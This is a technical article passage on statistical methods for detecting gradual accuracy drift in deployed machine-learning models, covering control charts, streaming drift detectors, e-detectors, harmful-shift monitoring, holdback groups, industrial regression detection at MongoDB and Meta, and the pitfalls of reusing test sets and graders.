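This chart resembles the slope test, but its line must start from the known baseline. It also repeats the test at every release, with a threshold adjusted for the repeated testing.

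A trend chart matches the shape of steady drift, but this gives it little advantage over a chart that fits a single step. After n releases of steady drift, ignoring noise, a trend with the correct start date has a log-likelihood ratio of about d²n³/(6σ²). A single step fitted to the last two-thirds of those releases has 4d²n³/(27σ²), which is eight-ninths as much. Because both ratios grow with the cube of n, the step would reach the same threshold only about 4% later, which is less than one release in the running example.

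The main benefit of a GLR chart is therefore that one design works for many speeds of drift. When false alarms are very rare, the trend version has the best overall performance against steady drifts. Its drawback is the computation needed to reconsider every possible starting date at each release. Window-limited versions consider only recent dates, but a window that is short compared with the time needed to detect a slow drift discards much of the evidence. With one score a week, a full search takes no noticeable time. In a conference abstract, Knoth argues that practitioners should use GLR charts more in routine monitoring.

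### What breaks the charts

All these run lengths assume independent noise of known size around a known baseline. Accumulating charts have narrow limits, so small violations of these assumptions can change the run lengths substantially.

Successive scores may be correlated, for instance because the team replaces only some of the test questions each week. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* warns that correlation increases false alarms. If the correlation between neighbouring scores is φ and falls off as φ², φ³ and so on, the long-run variance of an EWMA rises by the factor

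(1 + φ(1 − λ)) / (1 − φ(1 − λ))

With λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.3, the average's variance is 1.74 times what the team assumes, so its standard deviation is 32% larger. The limits set at 2.7 standard deviations are actually at about 2.05, and by a rough calculation the average run length before a false alarm drops from 369 to about 100. Three-sigma limits on single scores would hardly be affected, because each score still has the same chance of falling outside them.

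One remedy is to model the correlation and chart only the residuals, the part of each score that earlier scores do not predict. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal. With φ = 0.3, a permanent loss of 1 point lowers the residuals by only 0.7 point after the first release, against noise of 0.95 point. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* proposes a central line that follows an EWMA of the data. This brings back the problem of a moving baseline, and the method needs extra tests to detect shifts better.

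The baseline is usually an estimate. Knoth's manual includes an EWMA that should average 200 observations between false alarms. If the user estimates the mean and standard deviation from 20 samples of five measurements each, the average drops to 144. In the running example, the typical error of a baseline calculated from ten scores is half the distance to the EWMA's limit. An error of that size in either direction would cause a false alarm about every 60 releases. If the baseline is too low by that amount, the EWMA under drift would also be expected to cross its limit at release 17 instead of release 13.

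The simplest cure is to take more measurements of the original release, if the team has kept it. Some charts also work without a complete description of the stable process. *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) gives a general method for constructing such charts when one feature of that process is unknown, and for approximating their false-alarm rates.

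A wrong noise level has a similar effect. On the reading test RACE-H, Miller found the correct standard error to be 10% larger than the naive one, so a team using the naive figure would set its limits too close. The EWMA's average run length to false alarm would fall from 369 to about 200. On DROP, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, false alarms would come every couple of months. Overestimating the noise makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

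Random wandering is harder to handle because it changes true accuracy. Suppose there is no drift, but each retraining moves accuracy up or down at random by a typical 0.5 point. The EWMA would be outside its limits in about 40% of histories after ten releases, and in 58% after 15. Half of those cases would be improvements. An alarm would correctly indicate that accuracy has moved, but it would not be evidence that anything will keep pushing it the same way. Wider limits would make these alarms rarer at first, but a random walk eventually crosses any fixed limit. The team would still need a test that allows for random steps, or several parallel lines of retraining, to find out whether the change has a consistent direction.

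## Drift detectors built for machine-learning models

Control charts come from factories, where an engineer measures a few parts at a time. A deployed model may make thousands of predictions between releases, so machine-learning researchers have developed detectors that process each prediction as it arrives. Some require data on whether each prediction was right. Others use only the inputs and the model's outputs, because correct answers may come late or not at all.

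### Detectors that follow the error rate

João Gama and colleagues published DDM, the Drift Detection Method, in 2004. It keeps a running error rate p over the i predictions since its last restart, with standard error

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

While the model is stable, p settles and s shrinks, so p + s tends to fall. DDM stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. It warns when p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and reports drift at three. The team then usually retrains the model on the data collected since the warning and restarts the detector.

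The running error rate averages over the whole history, so it shows only about half of a steady loss. A long stable history dilutes a change even more. Ignoring noise, if accuracy suddenly fell by 1 point, DDM would need another 23 releases to detect it after 50 stable releases, and 35 after 200. A CUSUM would need about ten in both cases.

Baena-García and colleagues designed EDDM (2006) to detect gradual drift. It counts the predictions from one error to the next. At a 10% error rate, this distance averages ten, with a standard deviation of 9.5. EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance, stores the highest value this sum has reached, and reports drift when the current sum is below 90% of that value. The 90% threshold is the same however little data there is. EDDM starts checking for drift after 30 errors, when the average distance still has a standard error of 17%, so the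 sum is quite likely to peak early by chance and then fall by 10% even if nothing has changed.

The Page–Hinkley test is a CUSUM that estimates its own baseline. If xₜ is the error at time t and x̄ₜ the average error so far, it computes

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − x̄ₜ − allowance)

and raises an alarm when mₜ is more than a threshold above its lowest earlier value. If drift begins at launch, the average rises half as fast as the error, so half of the loss disappears from the sum. After a long stable period, the average hardly moves and the test works almost like a CUSUM with a known baseline.

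Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from guessing how fast a system changes. Their detector, ADWIN, adjusts the length of its own window:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁.
3. For each split, compare the difference between the two averages with a threshold ε.
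4. If a difference exceeds its threshold, report a change, drop the oldest results and repeat from step 2 until no split exceeds it.

The usual threshold is

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance of the results in the window, and δ′ is the accepted error probability δ divided by the window length, to allow for the many splits. To save memory and time, ADWIN groups old results into buckets and tests only the splits between buckets. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, a software manual page, uses 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

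Under a steady trend, the averages of the two parts differ by half of the total change across the window, wherever the split is. With δ = 0.05 in the running example, the difference after 30 releases is 1.5 points and the lowest threshold is 2.1. The difference first exceeds the threshold at release 38. ADWIN then drops only enough old results to bring the difference back below the threshold, so the window stays about 37 releases long and its average remains 1.8 points too high. ADWIN handles a sudden loss much better. If accuracy fell by 3 points at once after 20 stable releases, ADWIN would report the drop after five releases and could then discard all the outdated results.

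The table shows when each detector would raise its first alarm in the running example if there were no noise.

| Detector | First alarm (release) | Accuracy lost by then (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with a fixed baseline of 90% | 15 | 1.5 |
| EDDM | 23 | 2.3 |
| Page–Hinkley, same allowance and threshold as the CUSUM | 25 | 2.5 |
| DDM | 29 | 2.9 |
| ADWIN | 38 | 3.8 |

The detectors differ in how often they raise false alarms, so this ranking is not fair. ADWIN is slow partly because its threshold is conservative. But unlike the CUSUM, the four detectors designed for machine learning all estimate the normal error rate from the same stream that is drifting.

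### Detectors that need no correct answers

A team that doesn't have the correct answers to check a model's outputs against can still test whether the data have changed. A two-sample test compares a reference sample, such as inputs from before launch, with a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, calculates the share of each sample that lies below each possible value, and takes the largest difference between the two shares. With 900 values in each sample, a difference of about 0.064 is significant at the 5% level. For normally distributed values, this corresponds to a shift of 0.16 standard deviations.

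Such tests work poorly on raw images or text, which have too many dimensions. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) therefore reduce each input to a score for how confident the model is or how normal its internal activity looks, and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to windows of these scores. No single score works best for every kind of change, so they combine 14 of them. Because all the scores describe the same inputs, their p-values are correlated, and the method has to correct for this, as a team must when its judges share errors.

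A statistically significant change in the data need not harm the model. With 90,000 values in each sample instead of 900, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect a shift of 0.016 standard deviations, which would noticeably affect the accuracy of hardly any model. Even a large shift can be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of two well-separated classes, one of which falls from 70% of cases to 30%. The error rate of the best classifier for the original mix would rise from about 2.1% to 3.0%.

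With the classes closer together, the same kind of shift became harmful or helpful depending on its direction. A classifier built for data with 25% of cases in one class has an error rate of about 12.7%. The rate rises to 26% if that class grows to 75% of cases, but falls to 8.7% if it shrinks to 10%. A test on the inputs would raise an alarm in both cases.

Under repeated retraining, missed drift matters more than false alarms. In the running example, the questions do not change, so a test on the inputs cannot detect the drift. A test on the outputs can raise false alarms, because retraining can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Dadalto and colleagues state that they assume nobody updates the model.

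Confidence is also an unreliable substitute for accuracy. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers on a handwritten digit missing from their training data. The classifiers could not classify it correctly, but their confidence was sometimes higher for it than for digits they had been trained on.

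### Tests that a team may check at any time

An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data, but monitoring requires repeated looks. Ackerman and colleagues simulated series of 100 random numbers drawn from a distribution that never changed, and tested each series' average after every number from the 20th onwards. Each of the 81 tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and about 23% of the series produced at least one. If the tests had been independent, 98% would have. ADWIN's guarantee has a similar limit because it bounds the chance of a wrong cut at each step, not over the whole life of a system.

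Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets. A bettor starts with 1 unit and bets before each observation that the system has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it had not. Without a change, the bettor's expected capital stays at 1. Statisticians call the bettor's capital over time a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A team can therefore check the capital as often as it likes and report a change when the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

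However, the bettor usually loses money while the system is stable. In the running example, a bettor who bets each week that the error rate has risen from 10% to 11% will typically have less than a billionth of a unit left after 50 stable releases. If accuracy then fell by 1 percentage point, the bettor would need about a year of weekly releases to win back the losses and reach 20 units.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new bettor with 1 unit before every observation and adding up everyone's capital. The total is

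Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

where M₀ is zero and Lₙ is the factor by which observation n multiplies every bettor's capital. For a release with k errors in 900 questions and bets on an error rate of 11%, the factor is

L = (0.11/0.10)ᵏ × (0.89/0.90)⁹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

which is greater than 1 if the release makes at least 95 errors. The alarm comes when M reaches 1/α, and the average run length to a false alarm is then at least 1/α. The proof is short. Without a change, bets cannot increase expected capital, so the expected total is at most the number of units that the bettors have brought in, which is one per release. If there are at least 1/α units on the table when the alarm comes, the average number of releases before it must be at least 1/α.

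The table applies this to the ten scores from the CUSUM example, rounded to whole questions. In that example, accuracy falls by about 1 point after release 10. The detector starts at release 7 with a threshold of 260, which guarantees that false alarms are at least five years apart on average if releases are weekly.

| Release | Errors in 900 | Factor L | Total M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 104 | 2.77 | 2.8 |
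| 8 | 85 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 99 | 1.63 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 82 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 101 | 2.01 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 95 | 1.06 | 6.0 |
| 13 | 113 | 7.22 | 50 |
| 14 | 96 | 1.18 | 61 |
| 15 | 100 | 1.81 | 111 |
| 16 | 108 | 4.24 | 476 |

The alarm comes at release 16, as it did with the CUSUM. Shin and colleagues also describe a version that uses only the richest bettor's capital instead of adding up all the bettors' capital. In this example, the richest bettor at release 16 started at release 11 and has about 140 units, so this version would not have raised an alarm yet. They recommend the sum because it is never slower at the same threshold.

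For a permanent loss of 1 point, the delay formula puts the average delay at no more than about 17 releases. Under steady drift without noise, the alarm would come at release 14, but the formula does not cover that case because it assumes that the system is stable again after the change. The guarantee against false alarms requires only that, whatever has happened so far, the next answer has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. Accuracy may therefore fluctuate as long as it stays at or above 90%, whereas the usual CUSUM calculation assumes that it is constant.

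Questions that come in groups break this condition, because one wrong answer makes other wrong answers in the same group more likely. The team could treat each group as one observation, but would then need a different formula for L.

The team also has to choose which loss to bet on. It can run several detectors that bet on different losses and average their totals, which preserves the guarantee, whereas picking the largest total would not. Shin and colleagues tested such a mixture on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018, with a threshold of 1,000 games. It detected the Cavaliers' improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the framework to cases where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown, so the user would not have to specify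 a figure such as 10% in advance.

### Raising an alarm only for harmful changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitors should ignore changes that do little harm, since unnecessary alarms lead to expensive retraining. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The method then raises an alarm when

lower bound on error rate since launch > upper bound on original error rate + tolerance

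The upper bound comes from a test sample taken before launch. The method updates the lower bound after each new labelled case using a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. This guarantee holds however the inputs change, even gradually, provided the cases are independent.

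In one experiment, a neural network was trained on clean handwritten digits and tested on distorted ones. Only shifting the digits sideways consistently raised its error rate by more than the chosen threshold of 10 points, even though this looks like the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, which used photographs, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Both results support measuring errors instead of changes in appearance.

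Slow drift is hard to detect because the error rate since launch is an average over the whole history. Their simulations use a tolerance of 5 points and allow about 2.5 points for uncertainty about the original error rate. The average error in the running example would therefore have to exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm, which happens at about release 150, when the current error rate is 25%. A smaller tolerance and a larger original sample would help, as would starting a new test at every observation, as an e-detector does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) calculates a second series of intervals backwards from the newest observation and reports a change when the two series contradict each other. Its expected delay in detecting a harmful shift depends inversely on the increase in the error rate.

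All these methods need labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou and colleagues avoided this by training a second model to estimate the first one's errors, then tracking the estimates. They report good detection with few false alarms for shifts in inputs, class mix, location and year. But the second model is trained on past mistakes. If retraining causes new kinds of mistakes, or the correct answer for a familiar input changes, the estimates may stay low while the true error rate rises.

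### Experiments on sudden and gradual drift

Ackerman and colleagues compared detectors on 2,000 confidence scores in batches of 20, with an unfamiliar digit appearing only after batch 50. They repeated the experiment 50 times for each of eight unfamiliar digits. In the sudden scenarios, the unfamiliar digit immediately made up 25%, 50% or 100% of images. In the slowest gradual scenario, its share rose by 5 percentage points every three batches.

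Their main detectors tried every split of the data into before and after, using thresholds designed for repeated testing. The detectors seldom missed a change, except when the new digit made up only a quarter of images, or made up half of them but soon disappeared. Delays were longest for gradual changes because evidence accumulated more slowly. Ten batches after the start, the detector had received 200 images of the new digit in the most sudden scenario but only about 22 in the slowest one.

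The detector that looked for any change in the distribution of confidence had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%, while the one that looked for a change in the average had a rate of about 10%. A version that tried every split without adjusting its threshold almost always raised a false alarm before the change, so its low number of missed changes is not evidence that it worked.

Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a similar comparison on conformal test martingales, which grow when new observations look unusual compared with all earlier ones. They used the classifier described above, which has a 12.7% error rate, and changed the mix of classes in small or large steps. The error rates in the table follow from their set-up.

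| Change in the share of the harder class | Error rate at start and end | Their description | Consistently detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 45%, in steps of 5 points | 9% to 18% | Slow and benign | No |
| 50% to 85%, in steps of 5 points | 19% to 29% | Slow and harmful | No |
| 10% to 90%, in steps of 20 points | 9% to 30% | Sharp and harmful | Yes |

The martingales behaved much the same in both slow cases. The error rate rose by about 9 points in each, and the cases differed only in how far the rate was from the original 12.7%. A conformal martingale cannot use that figure because it compares observations only with earlier ones from the same stream. If the harmful change was already present at the first observation, the martingales did not detect it. Their evidence of a change could also fade as the changed data became the baseline.

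Researchers proposing a rival method ran these tests of conformal martingales, using one artificial dataset and one betting strategy. Their own method consistently detected a gradual drift, but the error rate in that test rose from about 13% to 29% within 1,400 cases, far faster than in the running example. The 2026 benchmarking framework described earlier leaves out incremental drift, so it does not show how the methods compare on slow changes.

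Prinster and colleagues proposed a weighted version of conformal martingales in *WATCH* (2025). The method reweights earlier observations so that the test adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm at more severe ones. This should reduce unnecessary alarms, but a harmful drift that looks mild at every step may be hard to distinguish from the changes the test is meant to adapt to.

### Restarting the detector after retraining

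Many of these detectors are designed for teams that retrain the model after an alarm and then restart monitoring. Restarting makes sense if retraining fixes the fault. But a team that retrains on a schedule and restarts the detector each time discards evidence that was still accumulating.

Suppose the team in the running example restarts its CUSUM every four releases and takes the current accuracy as the new baseline. The loss relative to that baseline never exceeds 0.4 point, below the chart's allowance of 0.5. The four shortfalls add up to 1 point, while the sum of four scores has a standard error of 2 points. The model could lose 10 points over 100 releases without the total shortfall between restarts ever exceeding half a standard error.

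Resetting the baseline harms detection more than resetting the sum does. If scores contained no noise and the team cleared the sum every four releases but kept comparing scores with the original 90%, the CUSUM would raise an alarm at release 20, compared with release 15 if it had never restarted.

A new release does not always require a restart, either. The e-detector tests the hypothesis that the error rate never exceeds 10%, regardless of which model gives the answers, so the team can carry the total over from one release to the next and keep the same guarantee.

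The new baseline may also be wrong. To estimate a retrained model's accuracy, developers often set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and repeat this with different splits. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) warn that such estimates are often biased in settings such as concept drift, and recommend test cases that resemble those the model will be used on. For example, if a team retrains using two years of data and tests on a random tenth of it, the test cases are on average a year old.

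Successful retraining can also hide faster drift. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% just after each monthly retraining, then falls by half a point before the next one. A year later, it falls by 2 points between retrainings because the world is changing faster. A team that scores the model only at release will still measure 90% every time, even though users have a less accurate model for most of the month and a missed retraining would now reduce accuracy by four times as much.

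The problem is more acute for models that adapt continuously to unlabelled data. Adaptation can prolong a model's useful life but may eventually fail. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer et al., 2025) therefore extends risk tracking to such models, to detect when one has become bad enough to need proper retraining.

### Late labels and labels that the model changes

If correct answers arrive eight weeks late, every method that needs them is at least eight weeks slower. In the running example, again ignoring noise, the e-detector's alarm would come at release 22 instead of 14. By then, the accumulated shortfall would be 25 points instead of 10.5. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive late and in batches, but the labels that arrive first may not be typical. A lender, for example, may learn about a default within months but must wait years to know that a loan has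 been fully repaid.

A team can supplement scarce true labels with cheap ones, for instance from an automatic judge. Prediction-powered estimation takes the average judged error on a large sample and adds the average difference between true and judged errors on a small sample that has both kinds of label. This correction removes any constant leniency in the judge. If the judge is wrong about 2% of answers, 900 true labels and a very large judged sample give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, half that from the true labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to deployed models.

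Sometimes a model's predictions change the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 80 would deteriorate without treatment. If staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the 80 cases, only 40 patients deteriorate. The share of correct warnings appears to drop from 80% to 40%, although the model is as good as before. A drift detector would raise an alarm even though the treatment worked, and a model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk without treatment by half.

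Predictions can also prevent labels from existing. A lender finds out whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them. If retraining makes a model reject more good applicants each time, none of these mistakes will appear in the repayment data, and the default rate among the remaining borrowers may even fall.

The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants that the model rejects. If the model rejects 5,000 people a week and the lender approves 2% of them at random, it gets 100 outcomes a week, from which it can estimate the share of wrongly rejected applicants with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Detecting a slow change would therefore take many weeks of making loans that the model predicts will lose money. A hospital cannot randomly withhold treatment from patients it believes to be in danger, so it would have to use its treatment records to estimate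 what would have happened without the warnings.

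## Fixed references and how they wear out

In the running example, every check that reliably found the decline compared the model with a reference that did not decline with it. But tests also change, and a score recorded at launch is a sound reference only while the test still measures the same thing.

The systematic part of a score, bₜ, can be split into a change in the model, aₜ, and a change in the measurement, cₜ, such as a more lenient grader:

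new release: m + aₜ + cₜ + noise

original version, tested on the same day: m + cₜ + noise

The difference is aₜ plus noise. The measurement change cancels, but only if it affects both versions equally. Teams use four main references.

| Reference | What the team keeps fixed | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | Questions and accepted answers | Repeated use, outdated answers, models that recognise the test |
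| Retained version | An old release, run beside the new one | It stops running, or its tools and data disappear |
| Holdback group | The version that some users receive | Users leave, and the old version needs repairs |
| Fresh expert judgement | The grading standard | Experts disagree or become stricter or more lenient |

To check whether the experts' standards have changed, a team can mix old answers into each new batch without labelling them. If the marks for the old answers rise, the experts have become more lenient. Disagreement between experts is harder to remove. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, asked 14 specialists to mark changes in 1,500 histories of software speed. Agreement was high overall, but many of the changes were noticed by only some of the experts, and they rated about a third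 of the histories as difficult or impossible to judge.

### Comparing versions on the same questions

A retained version is most useful when it answers the same questions as the new one. If each score has variance σ² and the two scores have correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The difference has a standard deviation of 1.41σ with separate questions, where the correlation ρ is zero, and 0.45σ with shared questions and a ρ of 0.9. The variance is ten times smaller in the second case, so 900 shared questions give the same precision as 9,000 separate questions for each version.

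If two versions are each right 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.9 means they share most of their mistakes. Both miss the same 9.1% of questions, and each misses another 0.9% that the other gets right. They disagree on about 16 of the 900 questions, and only those 16 add noise to the difference.

In the running example, a single comparison with the original has an 80% chance of being significant once the loss reaches 2.8 standard errors. That is 4 points with separate questions but 1.25 points with shared ones, so by sharing questions the team could expect to detect the decline at about release 13 instead of release 40.

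The advantage shrinks as retraining makes the versions less alike. It is also small if a model's answers to the same question vary at random. In Miller's example, two answers to the same question have a correlation of a third. At that correlation, even the score differences between a model and itself would have a spread of 1.15σ, unless the team asked each question several times.

### Performance testing at MongoDB

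Similarly, thousands of small code changes can gradually slow a program down. The database company MongoDB runs thousands of speed tests, most of them every two or 24 hours. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's first automatic check, which compared each result with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release. By default, a difference of more than 10% raised an alarm.

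MongoDB wanted the check to catch gradual decline as well as sudden drops. If a program lost 0.5% of its speed each week, a comparison with the previous week would always show a 0.5% loss. A comparison with the stable release would show a 10% loss after about 20 weeks, unless a new stable release replaced the baseline first.

The fixed threshold caused too many false alarms, because some tests varied by up to 20% between runs. Over five months, the check opened 2,393 tickets, which led to only 24 useful ones. MongoDB replaced it with an algorithm called E-Divisive means. For every split of a test's history into n earlier and m later results, the algorithm calculates

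Q = mn/(m + n) × (2 × average distance between earlier and later results − average distance among earlier results − average distance among later results)

The algorithm takes the split with the highest Q as the candidate, then shuffles the results to measure how large Q becomes by chance. If the candidate passes this test, the algorithm searches each side of the split for further changes. In three months of 2019, engineers had 178 code versions to review and linked 126 of them to tickets. Alarms typically came five or six days after the change because the algorithm needs several later results to detect it.

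MongoDB also runs "canary" tests, whose results depend on the test machines and not on the database, so the tests measure cₜ directly. If a canary result changes, engineers suspect the machines and repeat the run.

The E-Divisive means algorithm treats a history as a series of level stretches, which suits steps better than trends. Costa and colleagues compared 12 change-point methods on data from MongoDB, SAP and Oracle. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of changes found. The average F1 was 0.70 with standard settings and 0.90 with the best settings chosen in hindsight. They suggest that slow trends may be one reason the methods do worse on long histories. The comparison probably understates the problem with slow trends, since a change counted only if an expert had seen it on a graph.

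### FBDetect at Meta

Meta's FBDetect monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from live services. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *FBDetect* that the system can detect an increase of 0.005 percentage points in a service's use of processor time. The smallest increase that developers confirmed as real was 0.005 points, and the median was 0.048.

FBDetect reduces noise enough to reach this precision by measuring each subroutine, a named part of a program, separately. If a subroutine uses 0.1% of a service's processor time, an increase of 0.005 percentage points raises its use by 5%. If a service consisted of k independent and equally noisy subroutines, each would have 1/k of the total variance, and the smallest detectable change would be √k times smaller. Yoon and colleagues put the reduction in variance at 100 to 10,000 times. Splitting a test score into groups helps in the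 same way when the whole loss falls on one group.

Most apparent changes in live data are temporary, caused for example by server failures or shifts in traffic. In one month, the detector for sudden changes found 3.96 million candidates on Meta's platform for PHP programs, which runs on more than half a million servers. A filter for short-lived changes removed 99.7% of them. Further filters removed regular cycles, duplicates and cases where developers had only moved code from one subroutine to another.

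Developers received 217 reports that month. They confirmed 49 as real and 21 as false, and did not classify the rest. The number of missed changes is less certain. FBDetect missed none of the platform's recorded incidents in 2023 that it was supposed to catch, but there were only four incidents, and a small slowdown that nobody noticed would not have been recorded. Meta (2026) reports that the system now catches thousands of regressions a week.

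FBDetect, however, uses a moving baseline, which covers the previous ten days at the 0.005-point setting. A separate detector looks for gradual change by comparing the end of a recent window with the start of that window or the start of the baseline, whichever is higher. For advertising services, Yoon and colleagues list a nine-day window and a threshold of 0.1 point. With those settings, a subroutine whose share rose by slightly less than 0.1 point every nine days would never raise an alarm, although it would gain about 4 points in a year. Meta would need an older reference to detect this rise.

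### Users held back from updates

Online companies usually test each change on some of their users, launch the changes that do well and add up the measured gains. The Amazon paper *Overcoming the winner's curse* explains that this sum is too high because a company is more likely to launch a feature when its test has overstated the benefit. Suppose ten launched changes each showed a gain of 2%, or 20% in total. If the average proposed change does nothing and true effects vary half as much as the noise, only a fifth of the measured gain is real, as in the earlier calculation for selected candidates, so the actual total would be about 4%.

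Adding up separate tests also adds up their noise. If the team in the running example ran a separate comparison for each of 52 weekly releases, each with a standard error of 1.41 points, the sum of the results would have a standard error of 10.2 points. One direct comparison between the first and last versions would have a standard error of 1.41 points.

A holdback group provides that direct comparison. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* gives the example of withholding a feature from 1% of users and comparing them with the other 99% after several months. A company can also withhold all its changes from the same group. *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, by Goetz-Weiss and Cai, explains that this turns the changes into a single randomised experiment. The alternative is to correct the separate estimates statistically. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid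 Shrinkage* (2026) proposes one method, but such corrections rely on assumptions about how large true effects usually are.

A small holdback group makes the comparison noisy. With N users and 1% held back, the variance of the difference is

σ²/(0.01N) + σ²/(0.99N) ≈ 101σ²/N

compared with 4σ²/N for two equal groups. After a year of weekly releases, the model in the running example has lost 5.2 points. If the team grades one answer per user, it needs about 26,000 users, of whom some 260 keep the old version, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Two equal groups would need only about 1,000 users in total, but half of them would go without updates.

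*SQR* (2018), a paper on how to introduce new features, warns that most long-term holdbacks run for months and end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only for a definite purpose, such as testing a feature that users take time to discover. Such cases occur, and *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that effects in short experiments can differ substantially from lasting ones.

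Holdback groups also become less reliable over time. Users who dislike the old version may leave, so those who remain no longer match everyone else. The company must keep the old version running and cannot withhold security fixes from the people using it. It can start a new group every quarter, but each group then measures only one quarter's change, so the company must again add up estimates to find the total.

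### Calibration in clinical models

Hospitals can compare a risk model's predictions with what happens to patients. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the predicted event. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths among 1,000 surgical patients with equal risks, but surgery has improved and only 80 die. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.8. The standard error of the number of deaths is about 9.5, so the gap of 20 is just over two standard errors.

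The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so it would hardly change if everyone's risk fell by a fifth. Davis and colleagues built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed them over the next nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models ranked patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated their risk. In 2020, Davis and colleagues proposed a monitor that updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and uses adaptive windows, like ADWIN's, to detect when the errors grow.

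Real outcomes cannot become outdated as stored answers can, but they are a poor reference when doctors act on a model's predictions and prevent the events it predicted.

### Reusing a test set

A frozen test set gives an unbiased score only for models that nobody chose with its help. If a team picks the best of k candidates that it fixed in advance, and the noise is normal, the winner's score is on average too high by at most

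σ√(2 ln k)

For 1,000 candidates and noise of 1 point, this is 3.7 points. The error can be much larger if the team uses each score to design the next candidate. Blum and Hardt showed this in *The Ladder* (2015) with an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. For a test of 900 true-or-false questions, it works as follows:

1. Submit 1,000 sheets of random answers and record their scores.
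2. Keep the sheets that score above 50% and reverse every answer on the others. The sheets are now right on about 51.3% of the test questions.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the sheets.

The vote is right on about 80% of the test questions but would be right on only 50% of new ones. With k submissions and n questions, the expected test score is roughly Φ(0.8√(k/n)), so more submissions inflate the score and a longer test reduces the inflation. As a defence, Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

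Ordinary research seems to do far less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt two heavily used image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet. But improvements on the old tests came with even larger improvements on the new ones, whereas recent gains should have partly disappeared if years of reuse had caused the drop. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

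*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) proposes one explanation, that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Luck that all candidates share gives none of them an advantage. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the noise that differs between them is σ√(1 − 0.9), or 0.32σ, and the bound for 1,000 candidates falls from 3.7 points to 1.2.

This evidence is reassuring about rankings on public image tests. It is less reassuring for a team that uses the same 900 questions every week to choose among new candidates, or whose training data may come to include those questions. Even a small error can hide slow drift. In the running example, if reuse inflated the score by 0.1 point per release, it would cancel the decline and keep the score at 90%. A team can protect itself by keeping a second set of questions that it opens rarely and never uses to choose a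 release.

### New graders and outdated answers

If the grader is a language model, its developer may update or retire it. A team that has stored the answers being graded, and not just their scores, can have the old and new graders mark the same answers before the change. If the new grader marks 2 points higher on average, the team can subtract 2 points from later scores. This correction may be wrong for later releases if the new grader's leniency depends on the style of an answer, such as how confident it sounds.

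The accepted answers can also stop being right, for instance when a law changes. If 2% of the answers become outdated each year, a model that gives the current answers will appear to lose 2 points a year. If the team runs the old version on the same test, it will wrongly seem better than its successor because it still gives the outdated answers. The team can fix this fairly easily by removing the 18 affected questions from the 900 and recalculating all the earlier scores without them.

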